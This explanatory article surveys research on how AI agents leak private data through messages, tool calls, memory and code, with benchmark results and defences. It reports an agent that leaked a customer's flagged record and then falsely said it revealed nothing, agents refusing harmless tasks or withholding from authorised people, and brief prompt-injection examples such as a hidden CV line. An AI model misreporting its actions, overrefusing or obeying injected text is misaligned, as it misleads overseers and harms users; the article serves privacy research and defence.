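# How AI agents leak private information through the text and images they produce

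## What counts as a leak and how it is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail account, a calendar, a file store, a web browser or a terminal. People use agents to answer correspondence, write software and search company records, and most of that work requires material the user would never publish. A leak occurs when something the agent produces reveals such material to someone who should not receive it in that setting. The agent may state a secret outright or copy it into a form. It can also reveal a secret indirectly, when its wording varies slightly depending on what the secret is.

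Research on leaks uses the philosophy of privacy to decide who should receive what information, and computer security theory to decide whether an observer can learn anything about a secret from an output. The same email can count as a leak under one theory but not the other.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in some models, patches of an image) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete. The same input can therefore produce different replies.

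An agent puts this model in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes how the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats these steps until the task is done. The action is often a tool call, a piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls that result an observation.

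The context window is everything the model can read when it writes its next output. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, earlier turns, documents retrieved by a search step, notes from a memory store that outlasts the session, and the results of tool calls. The model receives all of these as one sequence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small formal programming language for agents, in which a conversation is a series of prompts and responses p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂ and so on. The model samples each response from a distribution conditioned on everything before it, joined end to end. Joining the text this way does not isolate confidential material from the rest, so any token in the window can affect any token that follows.

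Suppose an assistant has access to its user Maya's mail and calendar, and to one stored note about her health. The note says that Maya has epilepsy, names her clinic and gives the four-digit PIN for the clinic's website. Maya asks the assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Tom, a colleague, because she has a medical appointment. The assistant looks at the calendar, opens the note to see how far away the clinic is, finds a free slot and writes to Tom. By then, its context window contains the diagnosis, the PIN, the rest of Maya's week and Tom's recent mail. A good message would say that Maya can't make Thursday and offer Friday at ten.

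### Where the data comes from and how it gets out

Leaked data has three possible sources. The first is whatever is already in the agent's context window. The second is data the agent can reach through its tools and memories but has not yet read, such as the rest of Maya's mailbox. The agent has to fetch this data before leaking it, but this is often easy because, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, agents tend to have broader permissions than any single task requires. The third is the model's training data, some of which a model can reproduce without access to anyone's files, so the victim may never have used an agent.

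For a long time, researchers focused mostly on training data. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection of chats. Fewer than 8% covered either leaks through agents or the use of models to infer or collect facts about people. Much of the work on agents came after that review.

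A channel is any observable product of the agent that can carry information. Lahjouji and Colaco list the queries an agent constructs, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, what it writes to memory, and the final answer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, add properties that no one would think of as content, such as the length, formatting and style of a reply. In Maya's case the channels might work like this:

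| Channel | A leak in Maya's case | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The mail to Tom mentions epilepsy | Tom |
| Tool-call argument | The assistant copies the diagnosis into the "notes" field of the new invitation | Everyone on the invitation |
| Query | The assistant searches the web for meeting rooms near the named clinic | The search company |
| Link | The message contains a web address with text from the note inside it | Whoever runs that site |
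| Memory | The assistant saves "Maya, epilepsy, avoid Thursdays" to a store that her team shares | Later users of the store |
| Picture | A screenshot of free slots also shows the clinic entry | Tom |
| Form of the reply | Replies run a little shorter when the note is in the window | Anyone who collects enough of them |

Maya would probably notice only the leak in the message. Dong and colleagues observe that many interfaces show the user the final response or a short summary of the action. The agent can therefore send values inside a tool call without the user seeing them. With a chatbot, an operator could cover most of the risk by filtering the final answer. But an agent produces queries, tool-call arguments and stored notes before it answers, and other parties can read some of these.

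### With and without an attacker

An agent can leak private information without being attacked. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah recounts a live demonstration in which OpenAI staff had ChatGPT organise a Secret Santa. Although nobody had tried to trick it, the model wrote a group email that told everybody who was giving what to whom and asked them to keep their gifts a surprise. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a case close to Maya's, in which an assistant booking a lunch should use the user's free times and favourite restaurants without revealing their other appointments.

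Another adversary is the prying user or correspondent. Tom might write back to ask what Maya is seeing the doctor about. He is allowed to write to the assistant but uses that access to find out more than he should. Security researchers call this kind of adversary "honest but curious". He may not even have to ask about her health. The adversary Fairoze and colleagues study in most of their experiments sends the assistant ordinary requests and examines the ordinary answers.

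Even an outsider can use prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the model obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Similarly, a stranger could send Maya an invitation with a description instructing her assistant to attach any health notes to its reply.

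The post's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing user input to the database separately, so the database never treats it as a command. Language models have no such separation. David C writes that inside them "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He advises treating the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and limiting what it can do.

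An injection can cause a leak without changing the agent's task. Dong and colleagues study memos and checklists that claim certain personal details are required, for example for an audit. The agent does the job its user asked for but includes those details in its output. An injection can lead to theft only if the agent also has access to private information and a way to send it out.

Finally, an attacker can tamper with the model itself, by poisoning its training data or fine-tuning it, so that it hides messages in innocent-looking text for anyone who knows the code. Fairoze and colleagues distinguish research on such attacks from their own because these attacks require access to training or several cooperating models. Oversharing, prying and injection can all cause leaks from an unaltered model.

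### Contextual integrity

Whether the mail to Tom contains a leak depends on what Tom ought to know. The usual framework for that judgement is contextual integrity, the work of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. She rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy, or that sharing is bad in itself. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of the social context it belongs to, such as health care, school or the workplace, and a full description of a flow has five parameters:

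- the subject, whom the information is about (Maya);
- the sender (the assistant, acting for Maya);
- the recipient (Tom, in his role as a colleague);
- the type of information (her free hours, or her diagnosis);
- the terms of transmission, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle: in confidence, with the subject's consent, because the law requires it, and so on.

Changing one parameter can reverse the verdict on whether sharing information is a leak. The assistant may give Maya's diagnosis to the clinic's receptionist when confirming her appointment, but not to Tom. If Maya adds "tell Tom why, he's covering for me", the assistant may tell him, because she has changed the terms of sharing and nothing else. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) builds test cases by varying one parameter at a time. In one situation, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition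 and has Jordan's explicit permission to share it, and the person asking varies between a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger and a journalist. The paper uses 100 base situations for each of three parameters and gives the parameter five values in each situation, for a total of 1,500 cases.

The words "medical appointment" are harder to classify. Maya gave them to the assistant as her reason, but she may not have meant Tom to see them, and offices differ in how freely people share such things. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* lays out a procedure: identify the context, describe the flow by its five parameters, find the norms that apply, and compare the flow with them. The flow may conform, it may breach a norm, or there may be a "lacuna", where no norm covers it. A breach or a lacuna calls for a further look at who gains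 and who loses, at principles such as fairness and autonomy, and at the purpose of the context. Purpose matters in health care, for example, because patients who expect their records to reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. Lacunas are probably common when software writes to colleagues in someone's name, because the practice is new. Two careful people could label the same email differently, and any published leak rate depends on whose labels the researchers used.

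Researchers who turn the theory into tests usually simplify it. *NeuroFilter* (2026) represents a person as a list of attributes and values, with a rule for which attributes may be disclosed to each recipient role. Any disclosure the rule forbids is a violation. Nissenbaum accepts such shortcuts where the setting fixes the other parameters, as in a hospital's access system, but she warns that a description that omits parameters is ambiguous.

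Dong and colleagues instead add a requirement that a disclosure be necessary for the task as well as appropriate for the recipient. This brings in data minimisation, the rule that an agent should receive and pass on only what a task needs. Nissenbaum explicitly declines to equate privacy with minimisation. If the assistant tells Tom that Maya likes morning meetings when the task doesn't call for it, that is a violation under Dong and colleagues' definition but most likely not under Nissenbaum's. This difference alone is a reason to be careful when comparing leak rates from different benchmarks, several of which build on contextual integrity.

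Whether the theory needs a sixth parameter, for how the recipient uses the information, is still an open question. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, urged her to include it, and by 2019 she was inclined to agree. Agents strengthen the case for including it. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a customer's occupation may be acceptable to use for routing a support request but not for marketing.

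A recipient can also infer a sensitive fact from messages that never state it. In a story Nissenbaum retells from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest lets slip that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later, a man greets the priest at a party and says he was the first person to confess to him. A guest who hears both remarks knows who the murderer is, though neither remark identifies him. Maya's assistant could expose her in the same way by telling Tom one week that she can't drive to a site visit, and the next that she needs a room without flickering lights. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for cues that allow this kind of inference.

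Contextual integrity can in principle handle that, because we can ask whether the inferred fact should have reached Tom. Nissenbaum sees a deeper problem with data that has no meaning of its own, like mouse clicks or bare GPS coordinates, because privacy norms apply to kinds of information that people recognise. The length of a reply seems similar. Offices have no norm about how many commas a rescheduling email may contain, so if the number depends on Maya's diagnosis, it is not obvious how to describe the problem in the theory's terms.

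### When nothing leaks

The formal definition has no such gap. Hold everything in the window fixed except the secret. Let s be one value the secret could have and s′ any other. Nothing leaks if, for every possible output,

P(output | s) = P(output | s′)

An observer who sees the output then has no reason to favour one value over another, however much computing power they have. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Garby and colleagues state the standard probabilistic version for agents, which requires that two inputs that look the same to an observer lead to the same distribution over what that observer sees afterwards. Fairoze and colleagues reach nearly the same condition from the attacker's side. They use the term inadvertent context leakage for cases where harmless outputs depend on a secret in the context window strongly enough for an observer to infer it. They conclude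 that a real defence would have to keep the output distribution approximately the same whatever the secret is.

"Output" has to include everything the observer can notice. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email reading "rich!" only if an account balance is above some threshold. The email contains no figure, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. A refusal can also leak information. If Maya's assistant says "no" when Tom asks whether she has diabetes, but declines to comment when he asks about epilepsy, he can infer that she has epilepsy.

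The condition is also about distributions, so nobody can check it by reading one message. Whether "Could we do Friday at ten?" carries information about the diagnosis depends on what the assistant would have written, and how often, if the diagnosis had been different. Most tests rely on a judge, which is a model or program that classifies an output as a leak or not. A judge that only checks whether the text states the secret will miss this dependence.

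The assistant would be useless if the condition applied to the whole context window, because it could not propose a free slot without letting Maya's calendar affect the message. I think the theory is best read as using the norms to decide what is secret and the equation to test whether the secret affects the message. Maya's free hours may then affect the email to Tom, but the diagnosis and the PIN should not.

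### Counting a leak in bits

Real systems will rarely meet the condition exactly, so it helps to measure how far they miss. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A random digit holds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and a random four-digit PIN holds 13.3. The amount that leaks is the mutual information between the secret S and what the observer sees, X:

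I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X)

H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output, and H(S | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Tom learns that the first digit of Maya's PIN is even, the number of candidates falls from 10,000 to 5,000, so he gains one bit of information and about 12.3 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information is zero exactly when the output distribution is the same for every possible value of the secret. *NIFuzz* (2025), which looks for violations of noninterference in ordinary software, ranks violations by severity using a version of mutual information that holds the other inputs fixed.

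Small leaks add up over a conversation. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) takes X to be the entire transcript of queries and replies, and shows that if each exchange leaks at most ℓ bits on average, an attacker needs at least H(S)/ℓ exchanges to recover the whole secret.

Suppose there is an even chance that the health note is in the window, and the assistant's replies are short 60% of the time when it is and 40% of the time when it isn't. One reply then gives Tom about 0.03 bits of information about whether the note is there. By the bound, he needs at least 35 replies to get the full bit, which is what certainty requires. Even without certainty, if the replies are independent and he guesses "note present" when most of 35 replies are short and "note absent" otherwise, he will be right almost nine times in ten.

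Bits are a limited measure of harm. An assistant that prints the whole PIN in one reply out of a hundred, and reveals nothing in the others, leaks only 0.13 bits per reply on average, which sounds harmless. Whether Maya has epilepsy is at most one bit, but disclosing it could harm her far more than disclosing the PIN. The figure of 13.3 bits also assumes that every PIN is equally likely. People pick birthdays and years, so a real PIN often holds less information.

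### Differential privacy and error rates

Differential privacy relaxes the condition of equal distributions by a controlled amount. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and let M be a randomised procedure that produces an output from such a collection. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

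P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O]

With ε = 0 the two distributions must be identical. With ε = 0.1 one person's record can make any outcome no more than about 11% more likely, and with ε = 1 it can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. A common looser version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. The US standards agency NIST has published guidance on how to judge these guarantees, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

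Privacy losses also add up, so two releases at ε = 1 together satisfy ε = 2. Lahjouji and Colaco consider this the main difficulty for agents, since one session may involve many queries and the total has to cover them all. They list it as an open problem. Differential privacy suits large collections, such as training data, where no answer should depend heavily on any one person. It suits Maya's email less well because the email is about one person and has to depend on her calendar.

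A more direct way to describe a leak is by how well someone could detect it. Suppose a test takes the assistant's replies and returns yes or no on whether the health note was in the window. Its true-positive rate is how often it returns yes when the note was there, and its false-positive rate is how often it returns yes when the note wasn't. Fairoze and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the adversary's advantage. If the output distribution doesn't depend on the note, the two rates are equal for every test and the advantage is zero. Differential privacy also limits the advantage. If O is the set of outputs for which the test returns yes, the inequality means that the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. At ε = 1, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most about 2.7% of the cases where the note was present.

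The same two rates describe a leak detector, and its false alarms deserve more attention than they usually get. If an agent sends 10,000 messages and 100 of them leak something, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% will flag 90 leaks and 495 harmless messages. More than four out of five alarms will be false.

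## Oversharing in ordinary tasks

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) describes a typical leak by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with no attacker involved. Nora wanted a status update, so the user asked the agent to look at a to-do list and send her a quick message with whatever remained. No item was ticked, so the agent concluded that everything remained and sent Nora all twelve items. The items mentioned the user's plumber, vet and dry-cleaner, and a contact at an outside company.

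A similar leak happened outside the laboratory in 2024. After the engineer Alex Bilzerian had a video call with a venture capital firm, the AI transcription service Otter automatically emailed him the transcript. It included hours of confidential conversation that the investors had after he left. Nobody had attacked Otter, which was doing its normal task of sending people the transcript.

### How an agent comes to overshare

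Leaks often begin when an assistant searches the user's documents for material. Many assistants rank documents by how close they are in meaning to the request, so a document can rank highly even if the recipient should not see it. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a colleague in confidence about a plan to resign, and later asks an assistant to write to a manager about "future goals". The resignation is highly relevant to that request, so the search finds it and the assistant includes it in the draft. In the paper's tests, the search step retrieved a document containing a secret in 63% of the turns of conversations with someone who should not know it.

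*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) describes a simpler and now popular design, in which the assistant doesn't search the user's saved memories but has them placed in front of every conversation. The model then receives information about the user's health even when the task is to write to a landlord.

People say what they want done but seldom say what to leave out, so the request rarely helps the model sort through this material. "Whatever remained" could have meant every item on the list or only the ones Nora was waiting for. A human assistant would decide which was meant by thinking about who Nora is.

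The model then has to write something, and a fuller message usually looks more helpful. Asking for thoroughness makes oversharing worse. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues told an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 that its task was important and that it should be thorough and concrete, which substantially raised the number of leaks. When the user instead listed sources to consult without saying what in them was sensitive, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled. In both cases, the agent also passed on less of what the recipient needed.

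### Knowing the norm and following it

ConfAIde, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and six colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of whether language models respect contextual integrity. In the easiest tasks, a model judged how sensitive a kind of information was. In the hardest, it wrote up a meeting at which people had discussed a secret. GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but many later tests follow the same approach.

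ConfAIde gave models a text and a single request, whereas an agent has to work through many steps and post or change something on a real system. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) therefore ran agents on working copies of a discussion forum, a shopping site and the software platform GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks comes with a private text, such as a chat or an email thread, that contains both the information the agent needs and sensitive details it does not need. In one task, the text covers a proposed code change and the upcoming absence of someone called Rachel. The agent only had to approve the change with a short comment, but it also mentioned Rachel's absence.

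The six models leaked private information in 10% to 46% of tasks. Most leaks came from tasks that required a lot of writing. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether it would be acceptable to share the sensitive details, and concluded that such questions make models look more private than they are. This is true of GPT-4o, which gave the private answer 91.5% of the time but kept the details private in only 63.8% of tasks. But questioning a model can also make it look less private than it is, so its answers are an unreliable guide to its behavior. The paper's side-by-side comparison appears to list task-completion rates where the agents' privacy scores should be. With the privacy scores from the paper's main results,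 GPT-4 Turbo does about equally well on both measures, and the two Llama models kept the details private more often during tasks (88% each) than their answers suggested (75% and 82%).

Agents may also leak more when they operate apps themselves. In their main experiment, Goel and Gurevych gave agents the contents of the apps as structured text and collected one final message. Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of the scenarios it attempted. When it operated the apps through their normal interface, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output. Fourteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but Microsoft also reports substantially higher privacy risks when researchers turn fixed test examples into live environments.

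### Leaks that build up with use

A user may rely on an assistant for years, giving it many chances to leak. To study this, Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, on subjects such as income, health and relationships. The model performs about 45 tasks for each person, such as applying for a bank loan, and sees all of that person's facts every time. A fact may be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another, so GPT-5 labeled the facts for each task while playing three kinds of people, one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. The test counts only the cases where all three agreed, so the violations it includes should mostly be clear.

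A fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it in even one task where it should have withheld it. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. A user therefore can't infer much from one discreet reply about whether the next will be discreet too.

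GPT-4o leaked least, at 14.8%, but it also conveyed only 44% of the facts its tasks required. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, conveyed 58% and leaked 69%. GPT-5 conveyed nearly as much as Qwen while leaking far less, which shows that a model can be nearly as useful as Qwen without leaking as much. The models were better at choosing a relevant subject than at choosing which details about it to share. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14% of those it should not have received.

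Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested whether AI assistants would reveal a user's secrets to a curious acquaintance. They generated the messages, emails, blog posts and purchases of 48 fictional people and recorded who was allowed to know each secret. A model playing the acquaintance then spent up to ten rounds trying to get a secret out of the user's assistant. Averaged over five models, the assistants revealed the complete secret in 15.8% of conversations. The worst result was 26.56%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when the acquaintance asked directly. Hints and changes of subject worked almost as well as direct questions.

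The assistants also wrongly withheld the secret in 36% of the conversations with someone who was allowed to know it. They seem to have had trouble keeping track of who knew what, rather than simply being too talkative.

### Managers, colleagues and outsiders

What people at work are allowed to know depends heavily on their position. Fu and colleagues sort workplace messages into five directions: downward from managers to staff, upward to superiors, lateral between peers, diagonal across different parts of the organisation, and external to people such as customers and partners. They wrote and generated 125 cases, each with four pieces of information the recipient needs and four the agent should hold back. In one case, Alice, a data scientist, wants her department head to approve a bigger computing budget. The agent's search finds the usage statistics she needs, but also messages about her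 playing video games when the machines are down.

The nine models leaked at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. They leaked significantly more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than within the company, so they do respond to rank and to whether the recipient is in the organisation. They are much worse at judging whether a particular person should be told a particular fact. For example, some revealed the user's walk-away price during a negotiation.

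### Do more capable models leak more?

Fu and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 conveyed more of the necessary information than smaller ones but also leaked more. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer reduced leaks only slightly. The researchers suggest that small models leak fewer secrets partly because they overlook some in long documents, and that large models give more weight to the user's instructions than to unstated social rules. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

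Models that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, but the correlation was only about 0.4. DeepSeek-R1 leaked in the smallest share of cases but conveyed barely half of the necessary information. Qwen2.5 32B conveyed less than GPT-5 but leaked in 43% of cases, compared with GPT-5's 28%. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the opposite effect of size in their test, where larger models leaked less, although the improvement levelled off. The difference may be due to the material, since their test used short statements of fact while CI-Work used meeting transcripts and emails.

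Goel and Gurevych provide the best evidence that a capable agent can also be discreet. They tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Opus 4.7 included all the information it should have in 81% of scenarios and leaked private information in 14%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 97% and leaked in 98%. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%.

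These rates are high partly because of how Goel and Gurevych chose the scenarios. A search program altered everyday requests, tried them on other models and kept the ones where those models both finished the task and leaked. The resulting requests read like ordinary ones but are much harder to complete without leaking than a random sample of what people ask. The results are useful for ranking agents but are a poor guide to how often any of them would leak in an office.

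### Finishing the task without handling the data properly

Governments have also begun to test for this. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The study covers 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming new employees, processing a refund and writing public help pages from support tickets. Each institute built its own environment and ran every job ten times with each of three unnamed models. For each job, a judge answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions about whether the agent did the work correctly and handled the data safely.

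The agents met most of the individual criteria, but only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs met all of them, depending on the model and set-up. In one job, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asks who the supplier is and what the company pays. Two of the models handled the order correctly in all of Singapore's runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. The third model kept the supplier's details private every time and did the rest of the job almost as well.

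Another agent was handling a refund for a customer whose record carried a warning flag. In its reasoning, the agent correctly stated that it must not reveal the flag, but it then sent the customer a message listing the risk level, the watchlist status and the concerns about earlier refunds. It afterwards reported that it had revealed none of this, so anyone who checked only its report would have missed the leak.

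### Why the rates cannot be compared

The main tests give very different figures even for models of similar age, largely because each test counts different things. The ranges below are for models without added protection.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | A web task in which the agent uses any irrelevant sensitive detail | 10–46% of tasks |
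| Mireshghallah and colleagues | A fact that leaks at least once over all tasks and five attempts | 15–69% of facts |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | A complete secret that comes out in up to ten rounds of questioning | 6–27% of conversations |
| Fu and colleagues | A case in which at least one of four sensitive items leaks | 16–51% of cases |
| Goel and Gurevych | A leak of any forbidden item, in scenarios selected to provoke leaks | 14–98% of scenarios |
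| Baek and colleagues | A run that breaks at least one rule about handling data | 0–64% of runs |

The number of secrets matters a great deal. If each of n secrets leaks independently with probability p, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten secrets that each leak 5% of the time, this gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same assistant could therefore have a leak rate of 5% in a test that counts secrets and 40% in one that counts tasks. Real leaks are not fully independent. GPT-5 leaked 11.2% of the sensitive items in CI-Work, which would give a leak in 38% of cases if each of the four items leaked independently. Only 27.8% of cases had a leak, so the leaks must have clustered in certain cases, as they would if an agent pasted a whole list into a message.

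The two ways of counting can show opposite trends. As Fu and colleagues increased the number of items of each kind in a case from one to twelve, GPT-5 leaked in more cases but leaked a smaller fraction of the sensitive items.

Tests also differ in how they treat an agent that doesn't carry out the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, but it refused or deflected 41.9% of them. Goel and Gurevych therefore divide the leak rate by the share of scenarios the agent attempted, which raises GPT-5.4's rate to 18.8 / (1 − 0.419), or 32.4%. Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, so its rate stays at 14%. Baek and colleagues leave out safety questions about steps the agent never reached and report separately how often that happened.

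Other researchers combine privacy and usefulness into one number. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, use

score = 2s / (s + u + N)

where N is the number of items the agent may share, s is how many of those it shares, and u is how many private items it reveals. Suppose there are two of each kind. An agent that reveals all four scores 4/6, or 67%. An agent that shares one permitted item and no private ones also scores 67%, and one that says nothing scores zero. The formula treats blurting out everything as no worse than being half as helpful as possible, which many users would dispute. In Wen and colleagues' own experiments, a stronger attack reduced the share of private items that an unprotected agent kept from 35.5% to 8.8%, yet its combined score stayed at 66% because it also shared more of the permitted items.

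### Credentials in generated code

Coding agents often handle passwords, access tokens and API keys, which are strings that let a program use an online service. A well-written program reads its key from a protected store when it runs. If the key is in the agent's context window, perhaps because the agent has read a configuration file, the model can write it directly into the code instead. This is quicker, and the program works just as well. Once the code is public, anyone who finds the key can use it. Deleting the line later doesn't solve the problem, because the project's history keeps the old version.

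GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, examined public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for its 2025 *State of Secrets Sprawl*. It found at least one leaked credential in 6.4% of a sample of projects that used the coding assistant Copilot, compared with 4.6% of public projects overall. This doesn't prove that Copilot wrote the credentials into the code, because projects that use an assistant may differ in other ways, such as by being more active or connecting to more online services. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem.

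Baek and colleagues tested the agent's role more directly. One of the Korean institute's tasks required agents to move configuration files containing deployment tokens, private keys and internal server addresses from a private project into a public template. Two models scored perfectly on correctness, but no model was fully safe in more than one run in ten. A run could be unsafe without publishing a working password, since a server address may be enough to break a rule. Human reviewers who checked a sample of runs across all the tasks found that agents generally recognised passwords and API keys as sensitive, but did worse in less clear-cut settings, such as an internal support email that should not have included a user's access token.

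### Telling the agent to be careful

The simplest remedy is a privacy instruction in the system prompt. Zharmagambetov and colleagues told their agents that the private text might contain information they should not use, listed the kinds of data that count as sensitive, and added worked examples. GPT-4o then kept the sensitive data private in 91.5% of tasks, up from 63.8%, and all six models scored between 82% and 94%. Task completion fell by about 2 to 6 percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests such as commenting on a post. The relative loss was larger, because no model had completed even half of the tasks without the instruction.

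In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, an instruction to safeguard secrets reduced the average leak rate from 15.8% to 5.12%. The paper's summary compares 5.12% with the worst model's 26.56%, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from 26.56% to 10.09% under the same direct questioning. Llama 4 Maverick almost stopped leaking, but Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, leaked more, going from 14.6% to 18.1%. On average, the assistants also became better at telling secrets to people allowed to know them. The search step still fetched secrets as often as before, so preventing leaks depended on the model withholding them.

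The instructions helped less in office tasks. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a general warning cut GPT-5's leak rate from 27.8% to 21.3% of cases, but it also cut the share of necessary information the agent conveyed from 93% to 81%. A second prompt asked the agent to think about the sender, the recipient and whether each item was appropriate. It reduced leaks about as much, and the agent conveyed 85% of the necessary information. Mireshghallah and colleagues had less success with privacy prompts, which tended to make models share either everything or nothing.

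Goel and Gurevych obtained the most encouraging results. They tried three instructions on three models. One instruction required the agent to name the recipient and say what would be appropriate for that person before writing anything. With this instruction, the leak rate in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of scenarios in which the agent included everything it should rose from 63% to 86%. The other two instructions also improved both measures. This may be partly because one of the models, GPT-5.4, had refused so often without an instruction that it had a lot of room to become more useful.

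For comparison, a separate model removed private material from each finished message. Leaks fell to 10.2% of all scenarios, but the share of complete messages also fell, from 63% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about the task and deleted things the recipient needed. An agent that has information about a message's purpose and recipient seems better placed to decide what to leave out. A general warning to protect sensitive data doesn't help the agent make that decision and mostly leads it to say less.

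### Training for discretion

Researchers have also tried to train this judgement into models. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first prompted models to reason explicitly about what they should disclose (the second prompt that Fu and colleagues tried on GPT-5). They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. With only about 700 synthetic examples, they substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while maintaining task performance, and the improvement carried over to an existing test with human labels. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the same method and the idea behind it, which is that models already know a lot about what is sensitive, so training mainly has to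 get them to apply this knowledge.

Wen and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train a small second model to advise it. Whenever the agent receives new material, such as an email, the adviser reads it and writes an instruction for the next step. If someone asks for Emily's meeting times and credit score, the instruction may be to confirm the times and decline to give the score. To train the adviser, the researchers collected conversations in which the agent had leaked something and cut each one off just before the leak. The adviser then wrote a new instruction, the agent took one more action, and the adviser received a reward based on what the agent shared.

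They tested this on 100 new scenarios in which another agent asks for a mixture of permitted and private information:

| Protection | Private items kept private | Permitted items shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% |
| Fixed instruction, improved after failures | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| Trained guard that blocks messages | 83.6% | 69.0% |
| Trained adviser | 94.2% | 80.6% |

The adviser barely reduced the agent's usefulness. The guard reduced it more because it rejected messages without identifying what was wrong, so an agent that had mixed private and permitted items would sometimes resend the same message several times and then give up. A well-tuned fixed instruction did nearly as well as the adviser, but the gap widened when the researchers searched for new attacks against each protection on the training scenarios. Under those attacks, the adviser kept 79.5% of private items private,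 compared with 55.1% for the instruction and 50.3% for the guard.

The choice of reward strongly affected what the agent shared. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the adviser only for privacy, the agent kept 97.4% of private items private but shared only 48% of what it was allowed to share. When they used the combined score from the start, the agent shared 87.4% of permitted items but kept only 45% of private ones private. For the version in the table, they trained the adviser on privacy first and then on the combined score. A developer who measures only leaks could easily train an assistant that protects private information but withholds too much to be very useful.

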